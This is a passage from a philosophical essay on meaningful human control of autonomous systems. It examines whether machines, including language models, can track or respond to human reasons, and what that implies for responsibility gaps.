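Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns recognition. They describe Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see this about yours. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Yet he recognises reasons in so many other cases that he appears to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard. If they reply that his pattern of recognition is too odd to count, they must also excuse him when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. They conceded that the degree of regularity is "a matter of judgment", but no degree gives the right answer about both slaps. Todd and Tognazzini therefore suggest adding a requirement that a person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

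A machine can present a case much like Tony's. A car might brake for 9,999 pedestrians out of 10,000, but the one it misses is always a person in a wheelchair. That car would have a very high overall rate of response and still not respond at all to the reason for sparing that person. Whoever sets the threshold for such a car must choose a percentage and also decide which reasons the car may never miss.

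Weak reactivity carries over even less well. A weapon that always detected children but would hold its fire for them in only one possible situation would be monstrous. Fischer and Ravizza can ask for so little because a person who could have followed a reason but did not is to blame for that failure, whereas nobody would blame a weapon for not using an ability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track reasons "in a sufficient number of occasions" rather than adopting the lenient standard for action. This leaves the number open, without Fischer and Ravizza's explanation of why a low one would be enough.

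Treating control as a matter of degree lessens the need to find a sharp threshold where there is none. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, point out that theories of responsibility have concentrated on the minimum that makes someone responsible at all, although people ordinarily hold one another more or less responsible. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to cover degrees of responsibility. Similarly, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to call tracking and tracing "criteria" for assessing how far a system is under control. This approach is less help to a licensing authority, which must either let a car onto the road or keep it off, and it does not settle whose reasons the car should be measured against.

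### A blank left on purpose

Defenders can reply that the condition leaves the relevant reasons open because they differ from one machine to another. Rain is relevant to how fast a car should go but not to which careers a program should recommend, so a definition that listed the relevant reasons would fit one machine but not another. Kozlovski makes this case for treating "reasons" as a placeholder. Similarly, the law requires reasonable care of both surgeons and lorry drivers, and leaves courts to decide what that care involves in an operating theatre or on a motorway.

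The comparison shows that whether a blank is harmless depends on who fills it in, when, and whether others can object that it was filled in badly. A surgeon on trial does not get to decide what reasonable care was. If a manufacturer could announce after a crash which reasons its car had been meant to track, no car would ever fail the condition. Cars could fail quite easily if a public body announced those reasons before the cars were sold.

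There is little agreement on how to apply the condition. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, thinks that meaningful human control still lacks explicit enough guidelines for practice, and that attempts to apply it have been diverging. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warned early on that designers who look for reasons in a loosely defined space of "relevance" may make arbitrary choices, and proposed a way of mapping the reasons first.

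### Near and distant reasons

Their *proximity scale* orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. When a car turns right, the driver's intention to steer is the most *proximal* reason, and her goal of doing well at work is much more *distal*. Distal reasons usually lie further back in time and are more complex. A plan to drive home, for example, is made up of many smaller intentions to turn, brake and change lanes. The scale extends beyond the driver's own plans to the norms and values of her society.

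Only the order of reasons on the scale matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that obeys someone on Earth after a delay of about fourteen minutes. Despite the delay, that person's intention to steer away from a crater is still the most proximal reason for what the vehicle does. The scale also helps to identify the people involved, because drivers typically have the proximal reasons, while governments express more distal ones through laws.

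To show how an engineer might use the scale, they give a simple algorithm:

1. Act on a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that rule 1 allows, act on the most proximal.

Lucy, who distrusts automation, is driving herself home through thick fog. Her car lets her because no reason more distal than her wish to drive conflicts with it. Then a wrecked car appears in her lane. She has not seen it and intends to drive straight on, but this conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely, so the car takes over and swerves around the wreck. If the law had banned manual driving, the same rules would have kept her from driving herself at all.

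The scale gives designers an ordered list of candidates for two of the blanks, the relevant reasons and the relevant people. The algorithm then selects among them by their distance from the car's behaviour, which is a poor guide to importance. Suppose a woman on her way to a job interview sees a man lying at the roadside and means to stop. Her intention to stop conflicts with her more distal hopes for her career, so under rule 1 the car drives on unless a still more distal norm, such as a legal duty to rescue, requires it to stop. Reversing the order would be no better, because any driver's impulse to speed would then override the speed limit.

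Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the algorithm only as an example of a policy that puts safety before individual freedom, and add that other policies are possible. They also say that which reasons a given system should track "remains a normative question" on which reasonable people may disagree. They are honest about the scale's limits, but an inspector who had the scale would still need someone to set the parameters.

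### Writing the boundary down

Designers set the parameters of a *moral operational design domain*, which could keep a car off the neighbour's flower bed. Car makers already use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain kinds of road and weather. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) extend this idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. A hammer can drive in a nail or injure a person, and everybody knows which use is normally acceptable. The researchers think designers should spell out the acceptable uses of a self-driving car or a program that screens job applicants.

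For the car, the list of moral reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving elderly people more independence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' hiring example is a program that scores recorded interviews by the candidates' words, faces and tones of voice. The employer may care about reducing discrimination, while the candidates may care about how they present themselves. The researchers want designers to discover such reasons through interviews, workshops and studies of past cases, then build limits into the system. Some of these limits have well-tested precedents. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, and "envelope protection" stops a pilot from giving commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

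They admit that moral limits are harder to enforce than physical ones. Because people disagree about morality and cannot quantify much of it, the boundaries of the domain "will remain blurred", and humans must decide when the system should depart from them. A written domain is still an improvement because it specifies limits, even if some are imprecise. An inspector can check whether a car that its makers meant to keep off lawns does so, and a cyclists' association can object that the document never mentions cyclists. Once such a document exists, a system can fail the tracking condition, and people can criticise the settings as well as the system.

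The document does not guarantee that the settings are good, and an employer who writes it alone may leave out whatever is inconvenient. It also does not specify what the hiring program should do when the employer's reasons conflict with the candidates', although both belong on the list.

### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that this last difficulty would remain however carefully anyone filled in the list. Kozlovski starts from *comparativism*, a common view that a choice is rational because of how the reasons for it compare with the reasons for the alternatives. On this view, it is rational to choose the better option, or to pick either if two are equally good, for instance by tossing a coin. Options are always compared in some respect, as when someone says sushi is better than pizza, meaning that it tastes better.

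Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, thought that often neither of two options is better, but they are not equally good either. Suppose a person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither would be better for her. Raz found it incredible that the two careers should have exactly the same value. A well-known argument supports him. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement in one would make it the better choice, but a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would not settle the matter. Kozlovski calls this kind of case *reasons underdetermination*, and follows Raz in thinking that people face it all the time.

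Options without a common unit of measurement can often be compared. Nobody can measure justice in units, yet an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas. The lack of a common unit therefore does not fully explain the difficulty of choosing between the careers. In the cases that interest Kozlovski, people compare the options and the reasons still leave the choice open.

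Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Some blame vagueness. If there are two acceptable ways of measuring baldness, it may be unclear whether Alex is balder than Bobby, and we can settle the question by adopting one of them. Similarly, someone could choose a more precise account of a good life and use it to decide between the law and the clarinet. Making a standard more precise in this way is called *precisification*. Ruth Chang holds instead that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A person can then commit herself to one of them, and her commitment creates a new reason that makes it the rational choice. Chang thinks people author their own lives by making such commitments.

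Kozlovski then asks whether any existing proposal would determine what an autonomous system should do in such a case. Restricting the system to normative reasons would not, because the reasons for becoming a lawyer or a clarinettist are normative but don't settle the choice. A moral operational design domain excludes some reasons, but those that remain may still leave two acceptable options.

The proximity scale looks more promising, since a system could always prefer one position on the scale to another. Kozlovski suspects that this works only if each reason has a numerical "proximity value", and that such numbers would be invented. For example, a program might advise an officer on how to deal with a mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions. Commanders have responded to mutinies with everything from negotiation to executions. An engineer could give each consideration a weight and compute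 the best response, but Kozlovski thinks it absurd to suppose that the result would reveal something true about justice, deterrence and reconciliation.

This reading of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio is uncharitable. They say that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value", and reasons can be ordered without being measured, just as children can be lined up by height without a ruler. Proximity is also closeness to the system's behaviour, whereas the weights in the mutiny example represent importance. Kozlovski's conclusion still survives these objections. If the conflicting reasons lie at different distances, the algorithm selects between them because of a policy someone adopted, not because the reasons favour one side. If they lie at the same distance, as two laws or two values might, it selects neither.

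A defender of the tracking condition could accept all this and deny that it is a problem. If the reasons permit either of two options, a system that takes either one has not acted against them. On this view, tracking requires only that a system stay within the range of acceptable options, and change its behaviour when a change in the reasons makes an option unacceptable. This amendment seems sensible. It also fits the mutiny, where some responses would be clearly wrong even though no single one is best.

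But the amendment weakens the condition. If Raz is right about how common these cases are, much of what autonomous systems do will fall inside the permitted range, where human reasons do not determine it. A hiring manager choosing between two candidates on a par may pick one today and the other tomorrow, but a program that thousands of employers use may reject the same kind of candidate every time. Each decision would satisfy the amended condition, yet it would still be fair to ask who decided that those candidates should lose.

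### Explaining a choice that could have gone either way

That is a question for the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Kozlovski thinks that underdetermination is a problem here too, particularly for programs that advise people on decisions. The paper distinguishes three senses of "responsible". A person may be *accountable*, so that others can fairly blame her. She may be *answerable*, meaning she is the one who can explain and justify the decision. Or the decision may be *attributable* to her because it expresses her own values.

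All three can fail at once. In a case that Kozlovski takes from a 2022 paper by Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and others, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited program. He has good reason to trust the program, but it is biased against Black women. Herbert could not have known that he was discriminating, cannot explain why the program advised against April, and did not reject her out of his own prejudice. The obvious remedy is a program that gives reasons for its advice.

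A choice is hard to explain when the reasons leave it open. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as the reason. Creaminess does count in the banana's favour, but the pear has its sweetness, and the explanation doesn't rank one above the other. The user learns why the banana was a good choice but not why it was chosen over the pear. This matters little for dessert. It matters more when a doctor's program recommends giving a donated organ to patient A and gives A's age as the reason, because patient B may have just as many considerations in his favour.

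Kozlovski accepts that such an explanation may be enough for accountability, since it can show that no plainly improper factor, such as a patient's race, influenced the recommendation. But to be answerable, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers built in, and she can hardly make the program's value judgments her own if she cannot see them. Because either patient would have been a reasonable choice, she may also feel she has no grounds to disagree, and gradually stop treating such decisions as hers.

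The worry about attributability is convincing, but Kozlovski may be asking too much of answerability. A doctor who chose between the two patients without any program could not give a decisive reason either. She could truthfully say that both had strong claims, that neither claim was stronger, and that she had to choose. If that is an adequate answer from her, a program that reported the same thing would have given her an adequate explanation, though it could not add that she had made the choice herself.

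### Whose commitment?

Chang holds that a person exercises her agency in making such a choice. When the woman commits herself to the clarinet, she gives herself a reason to prefer music, rather than discovering that it was the better career all along. A machine that faces two options on a par also has to do something, and its designers may give it a rule for breaking ties. Kozlovski suggests that future systems might incorporate commitments, but leaves open how. It is unclear whether a tie-breaking rule is a commitment and, if it is, whose commitment it would be.

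The easiest case is one in which the user has already committed herself. Suppose she has two good ways home, a quick motorway and a slow coast road, and neither is better. She decides to be someone who takes the coast road. Her car should now take that road because of her commitment, and should have taken the motorway if she had committed herself to that instead. Her commitment is a reason for her car in particular, and not for her neighbour's, to go by the coast. Veluwenkamp's difficulty with agent-neutral reasons, that they cannot show whose reasons a system is tracking, therefore does not arise here.

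The case is different if the manufacturer has set the car to prefer motorways. The engineer who wrote the rule may have thought hard about it, and he could commit to it in advance, as people often do with general policies such as putting family before work. But a commitment of the kind Chang describes shapes the life of the person who makes it, and it is hard to see how the engineer's commitment could give the passenger a reason to spend her evening on the motorway. She might adopt his rule as her own once she knew about it. But she might also leave the setting alone because she never thinks about it, in which case she has made no commitment.

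With the donated organ, even the doctor's personal commitment seems out of place. If she resolved to favour patients with children, patient B could reasonably complain that he was losing his life because of her view of a good one. A public rule adopted by a body with authority over transplants would be fairer, and the doctor could cite it when B's family asked for an explanation. The rule might be called the body's commitment, but it would bind the doctor because of the body's authority and the way it had reached its decision. Chang's account of how individuals shape their own lives does little to explain either.

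Many systems have no such rule, because they learn from past decisions. One might score patient A at 0.731 and patient B at 0.730, and recommend A. The difference may be an accident of the training data. No engineer decided to favour patients like A, and no hospital adopted a policy of doing so. The preference could be the machine's own commitment only if the machine were an agent, able to take a stand on what matters and bind itself to it.

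The absence of a commitment need not leave a responsibility gap. A hospital that knowingly let an arbitrary difference decide between patients on a par would be as responsible for the result as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. But the hospital would have to know that the patients were on a par, and a doctor who sees only that the program ranked patient A first cannot tell that the choice was still open. This is a good reason for Kozlovski's suggestion that systems should detect such cases and pass them to a human. Detection is difficult, though, because a program that scores every option will nearly always produce a winner. The winning margin, whether narrow or wide, does not reliably show whether the options are on a par, since the weights that produced it may themselves be arbitrary.

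## Can something that is not an agent respond to reasons at all?

A program that ranks one patient a thousandth of a point above another does not favour her in the way a doctor might. It has only put two numbers in order. Some critics of the tracking condition think that the same is true whenever a machine seems to respond to a reason, even if it does exactly the right thing. Their argument is short:

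1. To respond to a reason is to treat a consideration as counting in favour of something.
2. Machines do not treat anything as counting in favour of anything.
3. So people who say that machines respond to reasons, or track them, are speaking metaphorically.

Such metaphors are usually harmless, as when people say that water seeks its own level without meaning that it has motives. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make responding to reasons a condition of the kind of control that justifies blame, and a metaphor seems a weak basis for blaming anyone.

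### What acting for a reason takes

Davidson insisted that the belief and desire for which a person acts must cause the action as well as make sense of it, because people often have several reasons and act on only one. A man who visits his sick grandmother may want both to comfort her and to stay in her will. Either desire would make sense of the visit, but saying that he came because of the will identifies which one caused it.

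Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls a view of this type the standard theory of action. It requires the right kind of causal connection between mental states and behaviour, and a later example of Davidson's shows why. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would make sense of, but he did not let go for a reason, and the loosening was not really something he did.

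A natural diagnosis is that the climber never took the weight as a reason for letting go. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser argues that acting for reasons involves taking something as a reason, and offers this view as an alternative to both the belief-desire model and a model based on deliberation. The metaphor argument requires a theory of this kind.

Philosophers have disputed a similar requirement on inference. According to Boghossian (2014), someone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it, and draw the conclusion because of that. But if taking is itself a judgment, the thinker seems to need a further judgment to get from it to the conclusion, and so on without end. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we can understand inference without the requirement. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, keep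 a weaker form of it, on which a thinker implicitly takes the premises to support a conclusion when rules built into its cognitive architecture guide the step from one thought to the next.

The same problem arises for action. A nurse who sees a patient choking and rushes over acts for a reason, though she probably has no time to judge that the choking is a reason to act. If built-in rules can be enough for her to act for a reason, we cannot dismiss a machine merely because its rules are built in. A thermostat would still not count as responding to reasons, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are writing about steps between thoughts and a thermostat has no thoughts.

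Competence accounts require even less reflection. According to Susanne Mantel, for example, a person acts for a normative reason when her action manifests a competence to register such reasons, be moved by them and do what they favour. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road may show this competence even if she never thinks the words "a child may be following". On such an account, something must still move the agent, but she need not classify anything as a reason.

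The claim that responding to a reason means treating it as counting in favour of something can be read in two ways. If "treating" means judging, machines may well be unable to respond to reasons, but so are dogs, and many human actions are not responses to reasons either. If it means being competently guided by the consideration, people and dogs do respond to reasons, and it takes more argument to show that no machine could.

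### Why machines might fall short

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a robot that sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the woman's difficulty is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot has no desire to relieve her arms and does not know what aching arms feel like. We cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons; we can only reprogram it. Some algorithms target poor and traumatised people as customers for expensive colleges whose degrees are worth little, and no such algorithm has ever questioned whether this was right or stopped doing it on ethical grounds.

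Véliz traces these failings to a lack of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She holds that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. To test this, she imagines a "moral zombie" that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. If someone tells the zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, it steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to that person's reason, because it has never felt pain.

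The zombie example separates two complaints about machines. One is that they are rigid and cannot question the goals people give them, and the other is that they feel nothing. Only the second applies to the zombie, because it behaves just as we do and so would change its mind when we would.

Semler replies to this second complaint by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose that Aleks can get home quickly by a route on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against taking that route, and change his plans. Semler argues that none of this requires feeling. Someone who had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Véliz says that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. People usually do,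 but if we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of sensible moral decisions, we would hardly conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

This seems right, and it means a lack of feeling does not by itself prove that machines cannot respond to reasons. But Semler is writing about a robot that people might build one day, and takes no position on whether any existing system has moral concepts.

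Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that no set of rules captures good moral judgment, so nobody can program it. Semler answers that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine might deliberate without a rulebook. Machine learning has strengthened this answer, because nobody writes out the rules for a system that learns from examples. Such a system may still learn the wrong thing.

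Purves and colleagues' other objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. They compare autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier who kills only people he is permitted to kill, but to whom moral considerations mean nothing. Most of us would be uneasy about a policy of sending such soldiers to war, and they think we should be uneasy about autonomous weapons for the same reason. A machine has no beliefs and desires, and does not take anything as a reason, so on either theory of action it cannot kill for the right reasons. They regard this as a serious objection to such weapons, but think it could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

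Landmines are a problem for this argument. An ordinary landmine also kills for no moral reason, yet Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to an autonomous landmine, because only that one would *choose* whom to kill. The machine must therefore be enough of an agent to choose, but not enough of one to have reasons. If "choose" is a metaphor, the autonomous landmine is only a more selective explosive, and it is unclear why its lack of reasons should matter more than an ordinary landmine's. If the machine literally chooses, it is harder to insist that it treats nothing as counting in favour of anything.

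Another argument goes back to Kant, for whom morality presupposes autonomy, the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, interprets this idea socially, drawing on Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom. On this view, autonomous people make claims on one another, ask for reasons and answer for what they do. Someone who asserts something makes a commitment that others may challenge. Machines turn inputs into outputs without making commitments or recognising anyone as entitled to an answer, so Battaglia concludes that they cannot meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for guidance control.

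This is plausible as an account of being answerable to others, but less plausible as an account of responding to reasons, which can happen without any exchange. The woman who sees a stranger collapse and goes down to help him responds to his need before anyone asks her to justify herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not claim that a machine could have guidance control on its own, since their tracing condition requires a human who understands and accepts responsibility.

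### Tracking as mere covariation

The simplest defence is that "respond" never meant more than "covary", as the mercury in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's thermometer does with temperature. The claim that a car would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different is literally true or false.

The obvious objection is that a thermostat then seems to respond to reasons too. The coldness of a room is a reason to heat it, and a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold. A defender might accept this, since a thermostat is under its owner's control and nobody worries that it creates a responsibility gap.

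But suppose the owner has moved out and forgotten to switch the thermostat off. It goes on heating an empty flat all winter, although the cold is no longer a reason to heat it. Its behaviour covaries with the temperature, which is only sometimes a reason. The definition requires behaviour to covary with the *reasons*, so on a strict reading the thermostat does not meet the definition in the empty flat.

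The strict reading is better but much more demanding. No sensor can detect that a fact counts in favour of something. A camera, for example, only picks up light. Someone or something has to work out which facts matter and how. If people do this in advance, the machine will follow their reasons only in circumstances they foresaw. Véliz describes a program that avoids making people frown or cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. It would wrongly avoid vaccinating children, because vaccinations make them cry. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccinations, but the program would be wrong again in the next case they had not thought of. If the machine itself works out which facts matter, and keeps doing so as circumstances change, it comes much closer to responding to reasons as people do.

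The word "tracking" is therefore literal when it means covariation. However, a machine that covaried with human reasons across a wide range of new situations would be nothing like a thermometer, and the comparison makes the condition look easier to meet than it is.

### The whole of people and machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have another reply, because their "system" includes the human operators. They draw on the work of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who give the example of Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook. Otto and his notebook together do what an ordinary memory does. Similarly, a commander and her weapon may together respond to reasons even if the weapon alone recognises none.

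This reply answers the objection as stated, since the system now contains an agent. But the agent may do all the responding. As long as the commander can call off the attack, she can recognise the reasons, and the weapon only has to carry out her commands. Suppose she loses contact with the weapon and a school bus then stops beside the target. Only the weapon could detect the bus. So the reply works best when a person is at the controls, but the worry about responsibility gaps arose because of machines that act without one.

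We can make the reply more specific by asking what the machine contributes. Suppose the commander and her staff stay the same, but the weapon has a better camera or a more reliable radio link. If the whole arrangement would then respond to reasons that it now misses, the present weapon is limiting the arrangement's responsiveness. An inspector could investigate this without pretending that weapons recognise reasons. The drawback is that the verdict applies to the arrangement and not to the weapon alone, so the same weapon might pass with one crew and fail with another. That seems acceptable, and the same is true of the cockpit gauge that reads ten per cent too high.

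However, having people who respond to reasons in a system does not guarantee that the system itself does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare autonomous machines with "collective agents" such as companies and states, whose procedures can produce decisions that none of their members directly support. Suppose that three officers may approve an attack only if the target is military, the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and no gentler means is available. Each officer doubts a different condition, so each would reject the attack. But if they vote on each condition separately, all three conditions pass two to one, and the procedure approves the attack despite every officer's reasons for opposing it.

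### Ascribing reasons to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett's work suggests, against the critics, that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it successfully predicts what it does. To take the *intentional stance* toward something is to assume that it has beliefs and desires and work out what it would rationally do. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, does well to assume that it wants to protect its queen. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. If that is all it takes to have beliefs and desires, many machines have them.

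List thinks that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He proposes instead that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is *evidence* that a thing really has them, just as the success of explanations that appeal to gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A critic may say that machines only behave as if they had goals, and are just carrying out algorithms. List replies that both descriptions can be true. A voter's brain consists of neurons that send signals, and it is still true that she voted as she did because she wanted lower taxes.

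Keshet (2026) objects in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the intentional stance explains how we anticipate a system's behaviour, but does not show that its states mean anything to the system. A thermometer that gives the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because only its users take the reading to be about the weather.

Defenders of the tracking condition would gain little even if Dennett were right. If a weapon will destroy its target whoever is standing nearby, we can predict it very well by supposing that it wants to destroy the target and does not care about anyone else. It would then have reasons in Dennett's sense, but they would be its own and might conflict with every human moral reason. The condition requires that we be able to predict the weapon from what the relevant *human* reasons favour, which is covariation again, described from the point of view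 of someone making predictions.

Véliz also sees a practical danger in speaking as if machines had intentions. She quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in related human concepts that do not apply to computers. If people blame the algorithm, those who designed and deployed it may escape blame.

### Machines as minimal agents

The remaining reply is that machines *are* agents, though of a modest kind. Drawing on Johannes Himmelreich, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe *minimal agents* as having states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and as able to reason, decide and act on their own. *Moral agents* can also respond to moral considerations in both thought and action. As a working assumption, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat autonomous machines as minimal agents and companies as moral agents.

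List's account helps explain why a machine might count as a minimal agent. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. An agent controls its actions if states like these are the "difference-making" causes of what it does. A person's mental state is such a cause if she would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. These two conditionals closely resemble those Nozick used to define knowledge, with an action in place of the belief and a mental state in place of the fact. A delivery drone that turns back because its battery is low may well satisfy them. If it does, its behaviour tracks its own goals in much the same sense as the tracking condition requires it to track human reasons.

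If this is correct, machines can act for reasons, but not yet for moral ones. A minimal agent, by definition, cannot respond to moral considerations as such. It is like a small child who wants a biscuit and knows where the tin is, but does not see her brother's hunger as a reason to leave him one. Her parents can still get her to leave one by promising her a story. Similarly, engineers can give a delivery robot the goal of staying two metres away from pedestrians. The robot's reason for stopping is that a pedestrian is less than two metres away, while the engineers' reason for wanting it to stop is that people should not get hurt. The two reasons differ but usually support the same behaviour.

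Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that such a machine might *emulate* moral control. If engineers built a real moral agent instead, the metaphor objection would disappear. But, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out, we could then blame the machine. Meaningful human control was meant to keep humans responsible, and it would be odd to achieve this by building something else that could take the blame.

### Do language models act for reasons?

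The weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind in 2015 were good at one narrow task and could not hold a conversation. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can converse about almost anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that as these systems got better at imitating human language, people would be more tempted to say that they "know", "believe" or "think". Developers have since turned such models into *language agents*, programs that also keep written memories and plans and act on them.

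*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner "language of thought" that cause behaviour roughly as common sense says they do. In a language agent, those sentences are in English. If the agent has stored "the meeting is at three" and "be there on time", and these sentences lead it to book a taxi for half past two, it comes close to having what Davidson called a reason. The paper allows that theories tying belief to the specific workings of the human mind may exclude such systems.

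In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question by asking whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. On representation, List discusses a 2023 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that some models represented places and dates consistently even when the prompt was reworded. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. People also form accurate beliefs because they need them for other purposes, such as getting from Prague to Toronto.

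*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and suggests that current language models already show some responsiveness to reasons. It argues that no exact algorithm could get a model through a demanding conversation unless the model could track human reasons, by which it means what users want. But what users want is at most a motivating reason, and may be a bad one. The paper also requires only *weak* responsiveness, which is too lenient a standard for anything that can kill. Finally, it asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own, which is a worrying question for anyone hoping to keep such a system under human control.

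Keshet argues that something that is not an agent cannot respond to reasons. On his account, a language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is and samples from the results, which is neither choosing nor deliberating. "Reasoning" models generate intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers, but they select among these by likelihood, consistency or an externally defined score, and never recognise one consideration as a better reason than another. A model may generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and later a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

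Part of this argument rests on Keshet's claim that models do not sample during training and learn only to predict the next piece of human text. This is true of the first stage of training, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and is adjusted toward those that earn a high reward. We therefore cannot infer that a model has no goals from the claim that it has only learned to continue texts. However, reinforcement learning does not show that the model recognises reasons, since a reward can favour an answer without the model grasping what is good about it.

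The argument from mechanism is also weaker than it looks. As List points out, a description of a system in terms of goals and beliefs can be true even if the system works by calculating probabilities. Keshet describes the calculation, but he needs to show that it explains the system's behaviour at least as well as any such description. His example of the promises is more telling because it concerns behaviour. If a model's verdicts depended on how the question was phrased, we would have good grounds for denying that they reflected a stable commitment. But the same is true of people, and whether verdicts depend on phrasing may vary from one model to the next.

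Others share Keshet's conclusion. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examined the architecture and training of language models and concluded that they are not agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It also considers the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that the words a language model produces are about things in the world, and concludes that even if they are, it does not follow that the model *means* anything by them.

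Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, and that we can test for that commitment experimentally. This would turn part of the dispute into a question about particular systems. Agreement still seems unlikely soon, because disputes about language models reflect much older disagreements about language and cognition, as Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

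The premise that machines are not agents therefore holds for some machines, such as a thermostat or a landmine, but is doubtful for others. It is at least as plausible that a language agent that plans and carries out a long task, such as the one that manages a professor's correspondence, has minimal agency as that it has none. It is still unclear whether such a program can recognise a *moral* reason. It can write that turning away students would be unfair to them, but only experiments can show whether the reasons a model states are the ones that guide it.

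### What the word "respond" promises

The metaphor objection is not very strong as a claim about what machines are. It depends on a demanding theory of action, on the view that only beings with feelings can have reasons, or on facts about current computers that may not hold for future ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can also accept it with little change to their position, since they never required a machine to have moral understanding.

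The objection is stronger as a claim about the word "respond". In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, responsiveness to reasons helps to justify blame because it involves the ability to recognise them. If the woman at the window had stayed inside, we could have told her that she saw the man fall and knew what she ought to do. If responding to reasons only means covarying with them, we can't say anything like this to a car. The car's behaviour alone doesn't give us anything like this to say to its designer or owner either. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail to track reasons to people controlled by a phobia or a drug, which suggests that a system that does track them is like a healthy person in control of herself. The two are alike only in their outward behaviour, which is not what makes the healthy person responsible.

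A more sophisticated machine would not solve this problem. If a weapon recognised moral reasons as a good soldier does, the weapon itself might be a candidate for praise and blame, but that would not make its commander responsible. Commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do because of the orders they give and what they know or ought to know, not because the soldiers have consciences.

Instead of saying that machines respond to reasons, defenders of the tracking condition could therefore say that a machine must behave as the relevant human reasons require, including when those reasons change. They would then need a separate argument that this matters for responsibility. One such argument is that people can take responsibility for what they can rely on. Nobody thinks that brakes respond to a driver's reasons, but a driver with good brakes has more control over whether she hits anyone,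 and more responsibility if she does. Similarly, a commander who knows that her weapon will hold its fire when children appear can take this into account when she decides whether to launch it. But she needs good grounds for believing that it will also hold its fire in untested situations.

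## How can tracking a reason be told from merely matching it?

Tracking is fictive when a machine's behaviour fits a reason without depending on it. Suppose a weapon holds its fire near children in every trial, but all the trials took place in villages, and it was the low roofs that stopped it from firing. Its record would match the commander's reason for sparing children, but its behaviour would no longer match that reason in a city, where the roofs are higher.

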